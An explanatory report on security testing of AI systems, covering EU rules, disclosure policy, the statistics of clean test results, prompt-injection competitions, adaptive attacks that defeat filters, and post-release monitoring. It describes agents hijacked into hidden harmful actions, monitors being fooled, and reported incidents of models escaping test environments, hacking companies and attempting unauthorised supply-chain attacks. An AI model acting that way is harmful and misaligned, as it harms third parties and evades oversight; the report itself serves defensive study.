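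DORA lets a firm use in-house testers if the authority approves, there are enough resources and there is no conflict of interest. The specialists who study the likely attackers must still come from outside, and every third test must use outside testers. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers every time. Requiring more independence from more important firms is more practical than a single rule for everyone.

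None of these conditions requires skill in attacking AI. A team could meet all of them and break into a bank's payment system without ever trying to deceive its fraud-detection model. If lawmakers adapted the rules for AI systems, they would need to require machine-learning experience. They would also have to make the rules much cheaper to follow, because a start-up with one product can't pay for a three-month secret exercise. The rule that outsiders must carry out every third test would be easier to copy. The grants company could have its own red team test two major versions and hire an outside firm to test the next.

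### Volunteers and the law

Some of the most useful testers work without a contract. For example, an applicant might notice that the grants system's summary of her file includes a sentence about somebody else, and want to report it. ETSI's standard requires developers and system operators to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Such a policy usually explains where to send a report, which kinds of testing the company permits, how quickly it will reply and when the finder may publish. ETSI doesn't prescribe the contents, so a page with only an e-mail address might be enough to comply. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a coordinated disclosure policy for the products it covers.

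AI makes these policies harder to write. Conventional policies are designed for flaws that the company can fix before the finder publishes them. A weakness in a language model may have no complete fix, and it may affect hundreds of other products that use the same model. The policy for the grants system should therefore state whether the company will pass reports to the model's supplier. It should also state whether a misleading summary counts as a vulnerability, since security staff might otherwise dismiss it as an ordinary error.

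A hired tester has written permission to attack, but a volunteer may not, and good intentions are not always a defence. EU countries must treat serious cases of deliberate, unauthorised access to computer systems as a crime. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, requires each country to name a team that coordinates the reporting of flaws and accepts anonymous reports, but it leaves protection from prosecution to national law. Belgium introduced such protection in 2023, and Portugal followed in December 2025. To qualify in Belgium, researchers must act without intent to cause harm, do no more than is necessary to confirm the flaw, report it promptly, and get the national cybersecurity authority's consent before publishing. In the United States, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer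 crime law, but that policy doesn't prevent companies from suing.

It is often unclear whether these protections cover tests of an AI model. Someone who types misleading text into a public chatbot may well have breached its terms of service without having broken into any system. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, and that this discourages useful work. They propose "safe harbours", which would protect testers from both as long as they follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse the data they find. They oppose blanket immunity and warn against leaving neither the developer nor an auditor liable for harm.

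Even without new legislation, a company can promise not to sue or suspend people who follow its policy. But the promise binds only that company. The grants provider can't authorize attacks on its supplier's model or the government's tax register, and it can't waive the rights of an applicant whose file a volunteer opens. It could avoid most of these problems by giving volunteers a separate copy of the system that contains invented applicants and has no connection to the real register.

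## What a passed test shows

In October 2026 the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, urged AI companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). That is sensible as a minimum. But it is easy to go one step further and reason that a system passed its test, so it is secure enough. That conclusion depends on four premises:

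1. The test covered the attacks that matter.
2. Real attackers will not adapt beyond the attacks in the test.
3. The system people use is the one the testers attacked.
4. Somebody repaired what the testers found.

If any one of them is false, the system may be insecure despite an honest and competent test.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose testers send the grants system's language model 300 letters with hidden instructions, and it follows none of them. If each letter independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that none works is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. If the attack's success rate were above 1%, the model would therefore follow at least one letter in at least 95% of such tests, so the clean result is good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this an upper limit at 95% confidence. When no attempt succeeds,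 dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the limit.

Even a one per cent success rate matters, because an attacker may try many times. The table shows the highest success rate still plausible after a clean test, and what that rate would mean if attackers made 1,000 attempts.

| Clean attempts in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
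|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 10% |

The true rate may be well below the limit. But a system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 300-letter test about 74% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of breaking it.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the attempts are independent and that real attackers use the same mix of attacks as the testers. Suppose the 300 letters were ten ideas, each in 30 wordings. If all the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the testers have made closer to ten attempts than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. The 1% limit also applies only to letters like the ones the testers wrote, not to kinds they never thought of.

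Real attackers violate both assumptions. They learn from each failure, so their later attempts are likely to be better, and they reuse attacks that work.

### What large competitions found

Public competitions give some idea of how much a small test can miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models by planting instructions in material such as e-mails, web pages and code. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give no sign of it in its reply to the user.

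Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% is an average over about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 320, and the evidence for the other 24 scenarios would be roughly as strong as for the 300 clean letters.

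Two other findings are reasons not to rely on a low average success rate. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so the relevant success rate for someone who already has a working attack is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

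Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most outsiders would know much less. But a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and the rates also include many failed attempts by less skilled people, so the average is not an upper bound on what the most skilled participants could do.

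*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through outside material worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent, so a test using only typed messages would have missed the more effective route. On a benchmark subset from the competition, ten queries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% for most models.

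The best defence of the coverage premise is that testers do not need to try every attack if they can show that no attack could cause serious harm. Strict permissions can rule out some harms, such as the disclosure of other applicants' files, but they cannot rule out a false summary, because the model must be allowed to write summaries.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers can prepare a system for a fixed test because they can know the attacks in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, for most of which the original reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and improved them after each failure, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

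Attacks from a standard collection had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rely on careful instructions to the model, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested, which try to detect hostile text before or after it reaches the model, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

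Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants between them succeeded in all. So a provider that relies only on automated attacks may be missing things that people would find. (A hired team of two would not match 500 people either.)

Defensive distillation, which Carlini had helped to break nine years earlier, followed the same pattern. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

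A provider might reasonably reply that it needs to stop benefit fraudsters, not a team from three leading AI laboratories. The attackers in the study had advantages that most criminals lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their software had access to each filter's confidence score. The study also deliberately ignored how expensive an attack was. Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

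That argument is stronger if the test measures cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) that would cost less than about $14,000. Breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 took less than $300. These results concern safeguards against misuse, not the security of a system like the one for grants, but the estimated cost of an attack is a useful way to report any test.

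The cost of an attack also shows the limits of a passed test. If an attack on the grants system costs €14,000 to develop and a false claim is worth €5,000, a lone applicant has no financial reason to develop it, but a gang that can reuse it in 200 applications does. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although those for biological misuse took 40 times longer to find in one model than in another released six months earlier. A model that nobody has broken for $14,000 may well be broken by someone who spends more.

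The cost of an attack can also fall. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range, or practice network for attacks, that AISI had built. If models can do work that used to need a skilled team, a year-old cost estimate may be much too high, even if the system hasn't changed.

### Whether people use the system that was tested

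Usually somebody has changed the system since the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the grants system, testers might state that their results hold only for a named version of the language model, with access to one applicant's file and no connection to the internet. If a developer then gives the model a search tool, the results clearly no longer apply.

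A small change in settings can matter too. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,449 attacks from their competition against two versions of one model, Kimi K2. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version that reasons step by step before answering and 35% against the version that doesn't. An operator that turned reasoning off to save money would be running a system somewhat more vulnerable than the one tested.

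An update can also make a model more resistant to attack. In the same experiment, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, some of the attacks came from people trying to break the older model, and none came from people trying to break the newer one, which was not in the competition. The comparison therefore probably makes the newer model look more secure than it is. The same problem arises when a provider tests an updated model with last year's attacks.

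Testers sometimes change the system on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the permitted scope while completing a cybersecurity exercise. The institute switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and used other language models to simulate everything the model did. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

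Testing with the filters off was sensible because it showed what the model does when nothing stops it. But the result doesn't measure how often the public product attacks people. If testers leave every filter on and see no attacks, they learn little about what would happen if somebody got around the filters. A good report for a buyer would give both results.

Testers cannot always work on the live system, so some differences between the tested and live systems are unavoidable. The strongest reason to accept a result anyway is that the differences are irrelevant to the attack. For example, a new font on the web form is unlikely to affect how the scoring model processes a forged contract. But the provider has to make that argument for each difference, and the argument is only as reliable as the provider's understanding of why the attack failed.

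### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A report that lists 12 flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. Testing has always had this weakness, and AI has made it much more visible by finding flaws far faster than people can deal with them.

The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers and companies access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the state of the project on 2 November 2026, seven months after it began. It had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which 7,349 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger:

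| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

In the security company VulnCheck's analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity reports that the total number of findings grew by almost 12,000 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

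The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws is almost certainly too low. Garrity lists 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that credit Anthropic, more than twice that number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to the analysis, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and quietly fix flaws in their own software, which never appear in the ledger.

The 4,866 probably overstates the number of real and serious flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and the rest were undecided. So the backlog includes both flaws that need fixing and reports that need checking, and the same few people have to do both. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000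 candidates in October, of which the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000.

Slow repairs do not always lead to harm. Garrity found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws on his list. But nobody can know in advance which flaws attackers will use, and a leaked test report would make the flaws it describes easier to exploit.

AI can both find and repair flaws, but its repairs are not yet reliable enough to remove the bottleneck. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well two leading models of mid-2026 could repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The study covers only six difficult flaws and was written by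 employees of the security company 1Password, but its results are a good reason to have someone check repairs by attacking them.

All of these flaws are in ordinary software, where they are easier to fix. A programmer who finds the faulty lines in curl can rewrite them, and everyone who installs the update is safe from that flaw. A model has no faulty lines to rewrite. The behaviour that lets a hostile letter succeed is spread over the same learned numbers that let the model read honest letters, so a developer can usually only make the attack less likely. Training on attacks that had worked gave the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked little protection against new ones. They say that such training works better if the developer keeps generating new attacks during it.

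"Fixed" can therefore mean very different things in a test report. For a web server, it should mean that the attack no longer works, but for a model it may mean only that these 40 letters no longer work, or that the success rate fell from 8% to 1%. The provider should say which. If the remaining rate is too high, changing what the model can read or do is the more dependable repair, which Dziemian and colleagues also recommend for agents.

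### Box-ticking or evidence?

If all four premises are so fragile, critics can fairly ask whether laws should require these tests at all. Companies may buy the cheapest test that satisfies the rule, and even Brundage and colleagues list a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent problems. Nasr and colleagues say that defences that block nearly every attack in public collections are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If a law named such a collection, developers would train on it, and buyers would learn very little from the scores.

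A certificate can also make a regional government less careful. Without one, its staff might have kept checking large awards by hand.

These objections apply mainly to passed tests, because a failed test does not depend on the four premises in the same way. If testers get a false claim past the scoring model, they have shown that it is possible, regardless of the test's coverage or independence. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that producing such evidence distinguishes a penetration test from a checklist audit. Even a mediocre test may produce it, and the competitions did so thousands of times. Their organisers then gave the results to the developers, who could use them to improve their models.

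There is some evidence that testing safeguards and working with companies to strengthen them helps. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says safeguards are improving as the institute does this work, though testers could still get around every one. The institute has an interest in reporting progress, and the companies might have improved their safeguards anyway. But the institute's staff could hardly have advised companies on weaknesses before anyone had looked for them.

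Even an imperfect test is also useful to regulators. If an authority suspects a provider of neglecting security, it can use a dated test report to ask why the testers sent only 30 letters, or why a flaw found in March was still open in September. Without a test, it has only the provider's own description of its measures. If an attack later succeeds, the report shows what the provider knew and when.

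On balance, the case for requiring tests is stronger than the case against, as long as nobody treats a pass as permanent. People would be less likely to do so if reports gave the upper limit on the attack success rate alongside the number of successes. For example, instead of "passed", a report could say that none of 30 attempts succeeded, so the success rate could be as high as 10%.

### Monitoring after release

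Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, so that someone notices an attack or a fault and can respond. Officials have recently given it more attention because of incidents during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

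European Commission officials commented on the incidents on 31 July. One said they showed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly reports officials saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

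None of these incidents occurred in a released product that a customer was using, so they most directly show the need to monitor models during tests. They also show that a developer's assumptions about what a model can reach may be wrong, and a customer's assumptions are unlikely to be more accurate.

The legal consequences are still undecided. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

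Monitoring a released system can reveal when one of the four premises is no longer true. In the grants system, a sudden run of nearly identical certificates might mean that someone has found an attack the testers missed and is now selling it. A jump in approvals the day after an update might mean that the update weakened the model. Staff can also watch for attempts to exploit a known flaw that the provider has not yet fixed.

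Monitoring also has serious weaknesses. A good attack may leave nothing for the user to notice, which is why most scenarios in the competition by Dziemian and colleagues required participants to hide what the agent had done. They add that an agent's record of its actions is often too long and complicated for a person to check. Software can read the whole record, but if that software is a model, attackers may be able to fool it too, as Nasr and colleagues did with the filters. Monitoring an agent's actions is safer than monitoring its words, because an agent may report that all is well when the payments system shows that money left the account.

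Random checks can catch some of what automated monitoring misses. Suppose the regional government picks 300 approved grants at random each year and has investigators verify them from scratch, by calling landlords and employers. If at least 1% of all approvals were obtained by deception, the sample has at least a 95% chance of including one. The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 letters, but the assumptions are much safer because the sample comes from what real applicants did, including tricks that no tester thought of. The check works only if the investigators can recognise a false claim, and it finds fraud after the money has been paid. The government should therefore decide in advance how many false claims would lead it to suspend automatic approvals, and who has the authority to do so.
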